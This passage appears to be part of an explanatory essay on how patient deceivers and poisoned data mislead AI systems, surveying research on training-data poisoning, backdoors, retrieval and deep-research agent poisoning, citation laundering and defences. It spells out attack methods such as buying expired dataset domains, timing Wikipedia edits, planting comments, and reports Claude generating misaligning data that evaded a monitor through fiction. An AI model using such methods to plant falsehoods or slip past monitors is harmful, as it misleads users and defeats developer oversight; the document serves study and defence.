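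Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, studied how much evidence a very patient deceiver has to leave. In their model, a predator approaches its prey through a forest where other things sometimes make noise. When the prey is unsuspecting, the predator may be able to leave no trace by moving only during those noises. The shipping site's owner could do the equivalent by inventing nothing and leaving useful honest mistakes uncorrected. When the prey is already suspicious, the predator in equilibrium also has to move during silences, which produces telltale streaks of noise in the cases they analyse. A statistical monitor could look for such streaks, but they would appear only when the prey was already suspicious.

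Benabou and Laroque suggest restricting what insiders can trade when their honesty is hard to verify. This removes some of the profit from lying, so it can work even when nobody can distinguish lies from mistakes. A shipping site could bar its owner and staff from holding shares in ports or bidding for contracts that depend on its figures. That would do little to stop a government that wanted to influence such a contract for political reasons.

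### What small matters reveal about large ones

A person or an AI system that relies on a source because of its record usually assumes that a source that has been right many times will be right again. The theory of timing leads to an argument against assuming this when the stakes rise:

1. Large occasions are rare, so nearly all of a source's record concerns small matters.
2. An honest source tells the truth about small matters.
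3. A patient deceiver tells the truth about them too, because a small lie gains little and endangers the credibility needed for a large one.
4. Nobody can tell two kinds of source apart by conduct that they share.
5. The two kinds behave differently on large occasions, and the record contains few of those or none.

Reliability in small matters therefore doesn't show that a source will be reliable in large ones. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn computer security defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may already be able to do harm and be waiting for a better occasion.

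The argument depends heavily on the claim that deceivers tell the truth about small matters, and many of them don't. Suppose that 90 of 100 new sources are honest, five are hasty deceivers and five are patient ones. Within a year, readers catch the hasty ones lying. The proportion of deceivers among the remaining sources falls from 10% to about 5%, so a year of good conduct is some evidence of honesty. A second year adds no further evidence of honesty, because all the remaining sources behave well. A record also shows competence. Someone who has reported port traffic accurately for ten years clearly knows how, and the argument gives no reason to doubt that they could do it again if they wanted to.

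A long record is good evidence of ability and fairly good evidence against impatience, but it is little evidence of what a source would do when faced with a very large temptation. Axelrod inferred from the 1979 model that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents "just when the stakes get large".

### Are real deceivers this patient?

Many attackers don't wait. Axelrod and Iliev note that the Chinese army had been using its hacking tools for years in everyday espionage against American companies instead of saving them for a crisis. They suggest that the army may have expected the tools to become obsolete soon, or expected some victims not to notice for years. Either expectation would make early use sensible, but the model has so many adjustable quantities that it can fit almost any timing after the fact.

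Axelrod and Iliev count one case as a mistake. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics manufacturers need, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not repeat the threat with the same effect. China's position would probably have lasted for years if it had not stopped exports, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for a more important dispute. The case suggests that governments can't be relied on to wait, even when waiting would serve them better.

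Impatience matters less when the stakes are very uneven. If the deceiver values a gain next year at half the same gain this year (w = 0.5), the best policy with the ordinary die is to act on any roll. With the doubling die, the threshold falls only from the fourth face to the third. In the port contract example, the owner should wait unless a gain next year is worth less than about a fifth of the same gain this year. The people who carry out such plans may well be that impatient, since budgets end and staff leave. But the shipping site's honest work is profitable, so its owner makes money while waiting.

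The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators can study deceivers who have acted, but those still waiting for an opportunity, or who never got one, look like honest sources. The known cases would therefore include few patient deceivers whether such deceivers are rare or common.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, argue that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely to measure, that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, and that Axelrod and Iliev's model ignores what an attacker loses when discovered. In Paulson and Griffin's own model, gains and losses can change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should act immediately or never. When gains rose and fell at random, the best moment to act varied widely between simulations. But Paulson and Griffin chose that moment in each simulation after seeing how it turned out, which no real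 attacker can do.

In both models, there is little point in waiting unless a better occasion may come along. Adding losses from discovery would make the deceiver more cautious, and might lead some deceivers to give up the plan. Stakes are also easier to foresee in some fields than in others. A deceiver may not know when a war will start, but elections and contract awards usually have dates. With the die, the deceiver has less advance knowledge than those dates provide.

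The model fits retrieval and live data feeds better than training data. When an AI reads the shipping site through retrieval or a live feed, the site's owner can see the stakes and then publish the false figure. Training is so slow that a deceiver who relies on it has to act before the stakes are known, and so can hardly wait for the right moment.

Perhaps the most interesting objection is that a deceiver who has to tell the truth for years does a lot of useful work. In Salonen and Wiberg's example, a board is better off if it unknowingly appoints an opponent, because it can expect about 3.9 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Similarly, Jia Tan spent about two years helping to maintain a program that many people needed.

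Every period matters equally in that example, however, whereas a patient deceiver tries to save its lie for a period that matters more. Three years of slightly better shipping figures may not make up for one badly awarded contract. The accurate figures may also help different people from those the lie harms, as when freight companies use the figures and a port loses the contract. Deceivers can also choose truths that are worth little to the other side, as the British did with the letter about North Africa.

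### Starting small and setting limits

People who rely on sources can use the same theory to plan. The obvious precaution is to trust a new source only in small matters at first, so that an early betrayal does little damage. It is harder to decide how quickly to trust it with more. *Screening for Mr. Good Bob* (Kreps, 2018), an exploratory draft, analyses this problem as a relationship between two people.

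Alice decides in each period how much to rely on Bob, from not at all to completely. In the worst case, Bob dislikes treating her well and wants one chance to treat her badly, after which she will never deal with him again. If Alice relies on him slightly in one period and completely in the next, Bob will behave well in the first and betray her in the second. She has to increase her reliance so slowly that he would rather take a small gain now than wait for a larger one.

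Suppose a full-scale betrayal is worth B times what Bob gives up by treating Alice well for one period at full scale, and his discount factor is w. He will prefer to betray her now if her reliance in the next period is less than (B + 1)/(wB) times what it is today. Alice therefore has to increase her reliance more slowly when Bob stands to gain more from a betrayal. With w = 0.9, she can increase it by up to about 67% each period if B = 2, but by only about 22% if B = 10.

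Alice loses a lot this way if Bob turns out to be honest. At 22% per period, she needs 23 increases to get from 1% reliance to 100%. Over those 23 periods, she gets only as much benefit as about four and a half periods of full reliance would have given her. She will be tempted to speed up once Bob has behaved well for a while, but if he expects that, he has a reason to delay any deception. Kreps avoids the problem by assuming that Alice can commit to a schedule in advance, and admits that readers may doubt this.

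Building trust slowly also works badly against the most dangerous deceivers. If Bob loses almost nothing by behaving honestly, the highest safe rate of increase falls to about 11% per period, and if he is also extremely patient, it falls almost to zero. Publishing true statistics is cheap, especially for a government that already collects them. A deceiver this patient would wait through nearly any probation that honest newcomers could tolerate.

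Limiting what any single source can decide works even against a patient deceiver. For example, an AI agent might rely on the shipping site's figures alone when booking one container, but require an independent source before recommending a port for a large contract. In the doubling die, a limit of 8 would change the payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8. The value of the deceiver's credibility would fall from 20.3 to about 9, and the best threshold from 8 to 4. The average gain from each betrayal would fall from about 19 to 7. The deceiver would betray readers at lower stakes and do less harm each time, and readers would have more chances to learn what kind of source it was.

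If better lie detection cuts stealth in the doubling die from 0.4 to 0.1, the deceiver's credibility loses about a fifth of its value, but the best threshold rises from 8 to 16, so betrayals become rarer and larger. Better detection is still worth having, but without a limit on the stakes, it encourages the remaining deceivers to wait for bigger opportunities.

A higher limit may be acceptable for a source that makes money from honest work. Kreps shows that a partner who earns 1 in every period for good behaviour, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per period, gains from a single betrayal only if it is worth more than 10. For the shipping site, a lie would have to bring in more than ten years' profit. This gives some protection against a commercial owner, but a propagandist who runs the site at a loss has no profit to lose.

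These precautions put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A new site run by dockworkers may have the only accurate account of a port closure, but a system that gives new sources little weight will rank an established site with last month's figures above it. Newcomers may also become less frank. Morris (1997) showed that an honest adviser may hide the truth if telling it would make them look biased. In the model, the adviser can be honest when the decision is important enough, but when it is very minor, concern for reputation can prevent any useful information from getting through. Starting every source on minor questions therefore gives honest newcomers the most reason to say what sounds respectable. If the dockworkers' first discovery favoured a port known to pay for good publicity, they might not publish it.

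Limits can also penalise established sources, particularly in a data void, where few reliable pages address a question, so unreliable ones are easily retrieved. If only the shipping site counts containers at a small port, the AI system has no second source to check. It can refuse to recommend a port, or it can give the figure and explain that it comes from one site. It can also accept a second site that agrees, but this gives a deceiver a good reason to set one up.

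## Poisoned training data

A limit on how much a system relies on one source works only if the system can trace a claim to its source. A model that learned the false port figure in training usually can't, because the figure may have appeared in the training data without the shipping site's name.

A program called a crawler downloads web pages, including any that contain planted text, and other software strips out menus and code to leave plain text. Filters then remove spam, duplicates and pages in unwanted languages. The model processes what remains as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to make the tokens that actually appeared slightly more likely in similar contexts. A planted sentence changes the weights in the same way as any other sentence,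 so one copy usually has little effect and many copies have more.

An attacker might poison training data to plant a backdoor or to change which claims and choices the model favours in its answers. Testers will probably miss a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. The attacker can also plant it early and decide later when to use it, which avoids some of the timing problem with training data. Changing the claims a model favours requires no trigger, so a model that has learned that traffic at the port fell may repeat this to anyone who asks, including a tester. However, the false figure has to compete with every other page about the port. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also lists backdoor poisoning separately from targeted poisoning, which is probably the category for the port figure.

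### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could do so.

Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions. Their maintainers did not distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each developer had to download them. A developer could download an image months or years after the maintainers had collected it. If the owner of a domain stopped paying for it in the meantime, anyone could buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

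In 2023, anyone could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, by spending $60 on expired domain names. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired. Researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they sent back only error messages.

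They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images (0.00025%). The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time, without needing a trigger.

The other method used Wikipedia. Its volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on official copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before the program reached it. Volunteers might remove the edit within the hour, but it would stay in the copy for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles, and a larger share in 22 of the 35 other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep the real number lower.

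They found no evidence that anyone had used the lapsed-address method. They searched two datasets for addresses where both the owner and the images had changed, and the closest match was a site that someone had bought to show advertisements.

In both methods, the developer downloads something different from what a careful person checked. The shipping site's owner doesn't need this difference, because the false port figure can stay on the real site, at its usual address, for as long as the owner likes.

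### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that larger models were safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write far more to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

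With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

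The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the training data when Souly and colleagues trained a partly finished model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The same was true when they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger.

All of these are backdoors, so it is unsafe to conclude that 250 documents could change a belief. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so clean documents don't teach the model to continue it differently. Every accurate page about the port, however, counteracts the false ones. Users will also ask about the port in words that the poisoned documents never used, while a trigger always has the same form. If the port is so obscure that hardly any accurate pages exist, a few hundred false ones might be enough, but testing that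 would need a separate experiment.

It's also unclear whether the backdoors would last. Souly and colleagues didn't fine-tune their pretrained models into assistants. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### From a comment section to a dataset

An attacker who doesn't own a website can plant text on other people's sites by posting comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training dataset. The researchers simulated the process on saved pages and test sites so that no real site was poisoned.

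They divided the journey into three stages:

- The page has to have comments. The researchers found them on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use.
- The comment has to survive when software reduces the page to plain text. In the simulation, 71.9% did.
- The page has to pass the filters. Using those of an open dataset called Dolma 3, 5.5% did. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder.

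Multiplying the three stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Nearly all of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,300.

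The true number could be much higher. A site that displays comments may not accept them from strangers, or may block automated posting. Commercial developers may also use different crawlers and stricter filters. But 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is still a lot of text, given that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

Planted comments only slightly lowered the share of pages that passed the filters, from 7.2% with the original comments to 5.5%. The filters score a whole page at once, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it.

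However, 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain roughly 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the documents. Nobody has shown that so little text would create a backdoor.

Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repetitive instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning. Planting a belief may be harder than planting a backdoor, but the text used to do it looks much more like text a developer would want to keep.

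The researchers also tried automated advertising systems, which let strangers put words on other people's pages, but this didn't work. Common Crawl saves each page before the code that fetches advertisements has run, so it records empty slots. Even when a crawler runs that code, the main content of the advertisements doesn't reach the plain text.

### How far the comments moved the models

Graf and colleagues then trained models on text containing planted opinions that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They showed each model pairs of answers that were identical except that the two names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave the higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. Unpoisoned models did so a little over half the time.

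The table shows how many percentage points the poison added. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example conversations, and it contained no poison.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
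| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the smallest dose of poison raised the largest model's preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. After tuning, the same dose left it at 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. With the largest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. The table covers comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which are easy to filter out. Comments without user and assistant labels worked about as well before tuning, but tuning eliminated their effect in the largest model.

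Even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, is a lot of text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to get that many comments into the data, some 40 times the figure for 250 documents. The result would be a shift of about two points in a choice between two famous brands, which seems too small to justify the effort. However, a propagandist with many websites, like the pro-Russian Pravda network, doesn't depend on other people's comment sections. Someone who only wants one false claim repeated may do better with retrieval, where a single page can be enough.

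The table's trend is not a reliable guide to today's much larger models. The researchers fixed the percentage of poison, so the larger models also saw more copies of it, and the experiment can't show whether beliefs depend on the number of copies or on their share of the text. The preferences also concerned well-known companies, about which the clean data already contained plenty of opinions, so the results might be different for an unknown port.

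### Data that looks harmless

The Dolma 3 filters target low-quality text, not attacks. Developers also screen data for harmful content, especially the smaller datasets they use for fine-tuning, but a determined attacker may get past that too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers had Claude produce examples intended to leave a small test model misaligned, meaning it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

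The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and an outside attacker would rarely get to practise like this. But the developers of open datasets publish their filters, so anyone can test text against them.

Checking examples one at a time has a deeper problem, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poison with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples that contrast with it. In one harmless test, they fine-tuned a model to answer a user called Michael with archaic bird names, and it then took on a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to him. When they added examples that answered other users with current bird names, the rate rose to about 72% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. In another test, adding clean examples raised the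 rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

Their explanation is that when a model is trained only on the poisoned examples, the name and the task always appear together, so the model can't tell which one the odd behaviour depends on. The clean examples have the same task without the name, so the model learns to connect the behaviour with the name Michael. An auditor who tested a dataset's suspicious examples separately could therefore find nothing wrong.

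This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, because they added ordinary text after the poison. Clarke and colleagues mixed in examples that closely matched the poison, and when they used unrelated examples instead, the poison became weaker. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues covered the fine-tuning of small models and an image classifier, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to pretraining, where the clean text is far more varied.

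*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a related failure in which fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context led to unsafe answers in other contexts. Like Clarke and colleagues, it concludes that checking each example separately may not be enough.

Filters are improving in response. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that tries to predict which examples will cause misalignment. On 1,000 chat examples that had passed OpenAI's content moderation, it was best or tied for best among four approaches on all four models tested. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares examples by how they would change a model's weights instead of by their wording. This method can reveal that two very different texts have similar effects, and it can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight powerful chips.

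These filters look for data that makes a model behave worse in general, and a false port figure might not do that. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model the same false fact. The model became less misaligned when the training data described a world in which the fact was true than when the model still believed the truth after training. A false number in an ordinary table, among thousands of true ones, seems closer to the first case. A model that learned it would probably be wrong about that port but otherwise as honest and helpful as before.

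### What a clean history gets past

The defences against poisoned training data mostly check whether someone has tampered with the text and whether it comes from a reputable source, and the shipping site does well on both checks.

A dataset's maintainers can publish a checksum for each item, which is a short code calculated from the file. With a secure checksum, any change to the file produces a different code, so developers can discard anything that has changed since the maintainers made their copy. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to do this, and it stops the lapsed-address attack completely. It also discards a lot of good data, because websites routinely resize and re-save their images. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Checksums would detect the changes if someone bought the shipping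 site and rewrote its old tables, but not a false figure that was already there when the maintainers made their copy. They also don't help a developer who crawls the open web, where no earlier trusted version exists.

Waiting before accepting new edits helps when someone is checking them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before accepting an edit into its official copy, the share of bad edits that volunteers caught in time would rise from 50% to 90%. They warned that slow, subtle changes could still get through. Readers check so few of the shipping site's figures that a false one would probably survive any delay, unless the delay led to more checking. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new comments as riskier. That would help against planted comments, but it would help less with a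 statistics site, which is supposed to publish new figures.

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping these records in a signed log that nobody can secretly alter. The log entry for the shipping site's figure would be accurate, since the figure did come from the site and nobody changed it on the way. The guidance quotes a warning that such records can't show whether content is "true".

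The guidance also advises organisations to use data only from authoritative sources as far as possible, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. Using only authoritative sources would keep out most planted comments, and it fits NIST's observation that collecting text from a wide range of public sources makes models more vulnerable. But three years of accurate figures would make the shipping site look authoritative, and a supplier could honestly certify data containing the site's lie until somebody discovered it.

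Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a claim only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison them all. This test would expose the shipping site's false figure if the port authority and two trade newspapers publish their own counts. But if they all copy their numbers from the site, the false figure will look well supported.

Provenance records are most useful once someone has found the lie. The developer can then work out which models were trained on the site's pages, test their answers about the port, and leave the site out of the next dataset.

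## Poisoned retrieval and memory

When a system retrieves the shipping site's false figure, the figure competes mainly with the few other documents it reads for that question, rather than with everything in the training data. The answer usually links to the page the system credits, though the error may have come from a different one.

### How a page gets into an answer

When a freight buyer asks an assistant whether traffic at a port is growing, the assistant can only find pages that it, or the search engine it uses, has already copied into an index. Chen, He and colleagues point out in *MIRAGE* (2026) that many systems refresh their collections automatically from forums, code repositories and social media. An attacker may therefore only have to publish on a site that the system collects from.

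Next, the system ranks what it has found. Many systems convert the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They keep the documents closest to the question, often 5 to 15 of them. Closeness depends on what a page is about, so a page reporting that traffic fell is about as close as one reporting that it rose. An attacker's page is more likely to rank highly if it looks like a proper document. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) added false text to a collection of about 500 documents. Single false sentences reached the top five 26% to 39% of the time, while short encyclopedia-style articles did so 97% of the time.

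The system then gives the model the question and the chosen documents. If these include accurate pages about the port, the false one has to be more convincing. As the model writes its answer, it adds markers that link claims to documents. It usually produces these markers like any other word, by predicting what comes next, so a marker may not point to the document that shaped the claim.

PoisonedRAG (2024) was an early demonstration of this kind of attack. It inserted five malicious passages per question into a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time, according to *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). But the attacker had to know the exact question. One version put that question at the start of the planted text, which ensured a high ranking but made the text look odd.

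A newer attack by Chen and colleagues needs only one document and no knowledge of what users will ask. It uses a model to generate questions that different kinds of people might ask, then works those questions into the document while keeping it natural to read. It outperformed earlier methods on collections of long, specialised documents. The shipping site's owner doesn't need this method, because a page of port statistics already matches questions about ports.

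### A stranger's comment on a popular page

A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often lead back to the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to many of those pages. One bad page may therefore affect the report even when the agent runs many searches.

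Researchers gave three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Pages from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and similar platforms made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and Reddit alone supplied more than half of those pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products.

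For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They altered the search results before the agent received them, so no real page was affected. One addition recommended "Sol Azteca", a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM's report then described it as highly recommended and cited Reddit.

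| Agent | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invented entity, all runs | Reports naming it, when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The middle column of results is the product of the other two (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307). An attacker can raise the first factor by altering more pages. When the researchers altered three pages per topic, STORM named the invented entity in 46% of all reports.

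These tests added the planted words to the short snippet that a search engine shows under each result, and a real attacker can't control what the snippet contains. The researchers therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invented entity.

Success varied a lot by topic. When the altered page came up, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. The attack never started on weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-written pages came up for more than one question. In a separate test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

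All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting falsehoods on the real web, but they did measure what share of those agents' citations went to user-written pages. It was 12.1% for Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

In these cases a stranger borrows the platform's credibility. A thread ranks highly because many sincere people have written useful things there. None of the three agents filtered the text within a page, so a comment posted yesterday benefits from the same ranking.

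How long planted comments benefit from a platform's credibility depends on its moderators, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how many would survive moderation. Moderators of some supplement forums changed their practices after noticing similar attacks. But one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody exposed them for over a decade.

Agents could ignore user-written platforms. When Zhang and colleagues made Co-STORM do this, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they doubt that the score captures the value of first-hand experience. Filters for strange-looking text did worse because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments. A filter that removed awkward writing would have removed genuine comments instead.

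### An error credited to someone else

A careful reader who follows the link to a Reddit thread may notice that the recommendation comes from a single comment. In an attack that Guo studied and calls citation laundering, the attacker controls one document, and the model gives the attacker's wrong answer but cites a different document that the user trusts.

Each test question came with three documents. Two were genuine and contained the evidence for the right answer, and the attacker wrote the third. In one case the right answer was the actor Ryan Phillippe, and the attacker wanted the model to answer Colin Farrell. The attacker's document was an ordinary-looking article containing the false claim, followed by a sentence stating that one of the genuine documents confirmed the claim. The attacker's document contained no instruction to the model.

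On one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this raised the number of wrong answers from 1 to 68 out of 100. Redirecting the citation was much harder. Only 13 of the 100 answers were both wrong and credited to the trusted document, and the attacker's document was the main cause of only five of those. Across six small open models, the rate of wrong answers with the trusted citation ranged from almost zero to 64%. It rose to 84% for the most vulnerable model when the attacker's document included explicit instructions on what to answer and cite. One model that hardly ever cited anything was almost immune, so readers may face more risk from models that do cite sources, whose answers look easiest to check.

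The obvious defence is to have another model check whether the cited document supports the claim. Guo tried this, and the checker rejected 59% of the citations in answers that nobody had attacked. Many of the rejected citations were in sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which contain no fact to check.

Guo's own defence tests which document caused the answer. It removes each document in turn, runs the model again, and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. If Δ is the size of the change for each document, then:

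gap = largest Δ − Δ of the cited document

A gap of zero means the cited document had the most influence. If the gap is above a set threshold, the defence discards the most influential document and asks the model to answer again. With three documents, the test takes four runs.

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the defence cut laundered answers from 13 in 100 to 7, with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a short quotation from the trusted document, which gave that document real influence over the answer. Laundering then rose to 21 in 100 without the defence and 12 with it. The defence worked poorly on models that cite loosely even when nobody is attacking them.

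If the shipping site publishes the false port figure, the citation will pass both tests, because the site's page contains the figure and removing the page changes the answer. The citation is accurate, so it helps an investigator find the source of the error later, but it doesn't warn the freight buyer that the figure is false.

### When a high rating is deserved

A system could also rank documents partly by how reliable their sources are. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version of this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

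score = similarity × reliability

Peer-reviewed work had a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30.

The share of hostile documents in the top five results fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 documents to 14 across ten questions. The results improved for four questions, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. This was an easy test for the method because all the hostile documents were honestly labeled as user-written or AI-generated. Hostile documents were harder to suppress when the researchers gave them the labels of better sources. The weighting did raise the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%, but with ten questions even this larger change is only suggestive.

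An operator can look for a false label, but the shipping site's high rating would be correct, since 98% of its figures are right. Suppose the site has a weight of 0.90 and a blog by dockworkers has 0.50. When the site publishes the false port figure and the blog has the true one, the blog will rank higher only if it is more than 1.8 times as similar to the question. The rating improves answers about other ports but makes this answer worse, and a more accurate rating wouldn't help.

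Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried ratings that change with experience. After each question, a useful document raised the weight of its source type by 0.015, and a hostile one lowered it by 0.025, so two useful documents more than made up for one hostile one. The researchers also told the system which documents were hostile, which nobody could do for an undiscovered lie. If a similar rule rated individual sites, the shipping site could repair the damage from an exposed lie with two correct figures. To deter a patient deceiver, a rule would have to punish a lie much more heavily than it rewards a routine truth, but it would then be harsh on honest sites that make mistakes.

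### Two hoaxes that needed no patience

Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article that gave him an invented hot-dog title, and ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claim within a day. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account, in which Claude wasn't fooled and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly got the claim through retrieval, because it appeared in their answers within 24 hours.

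Ron Stoner spent a similar amount of time planting a false claim that he was world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered a web address for about $12, posted a press release written by a language model, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the press release. Both came from him, but they seemed to confirm each other, and several leading models then named him as champion. By his account, the Wikipedia paragraph had been up since early 2025, and someone removed it within minutes of his confession.

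Both men picked data voids. Stoner estimates that about ten useful pages exist on his question, and none of them named another champion. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on searches for Germain's topic is a flat line. If a few minutes' work can do this, why would anyone first publish honest shipping statistics for three years?

One reason is competition from established pages. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article claiming to have beaten Germain in a contest that never happened, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named him as champion. Germain told Scientific American that this was probably because other pages already mentioned his title, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. The port authority and trade newspapers also publish figures for the port, so a new website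 with a different number would be at a large disadvantage.

Credibility also helps a source get past filters and human checks. An AI service that reads only approved sites won't see a site registered last week. A company about to spend millions on a port contract will probably follow the link to the source of an AI's answer. It would give little weight to a Reddit comment or an unknown website, but it might well accept a figure from a site its staff have used for years.

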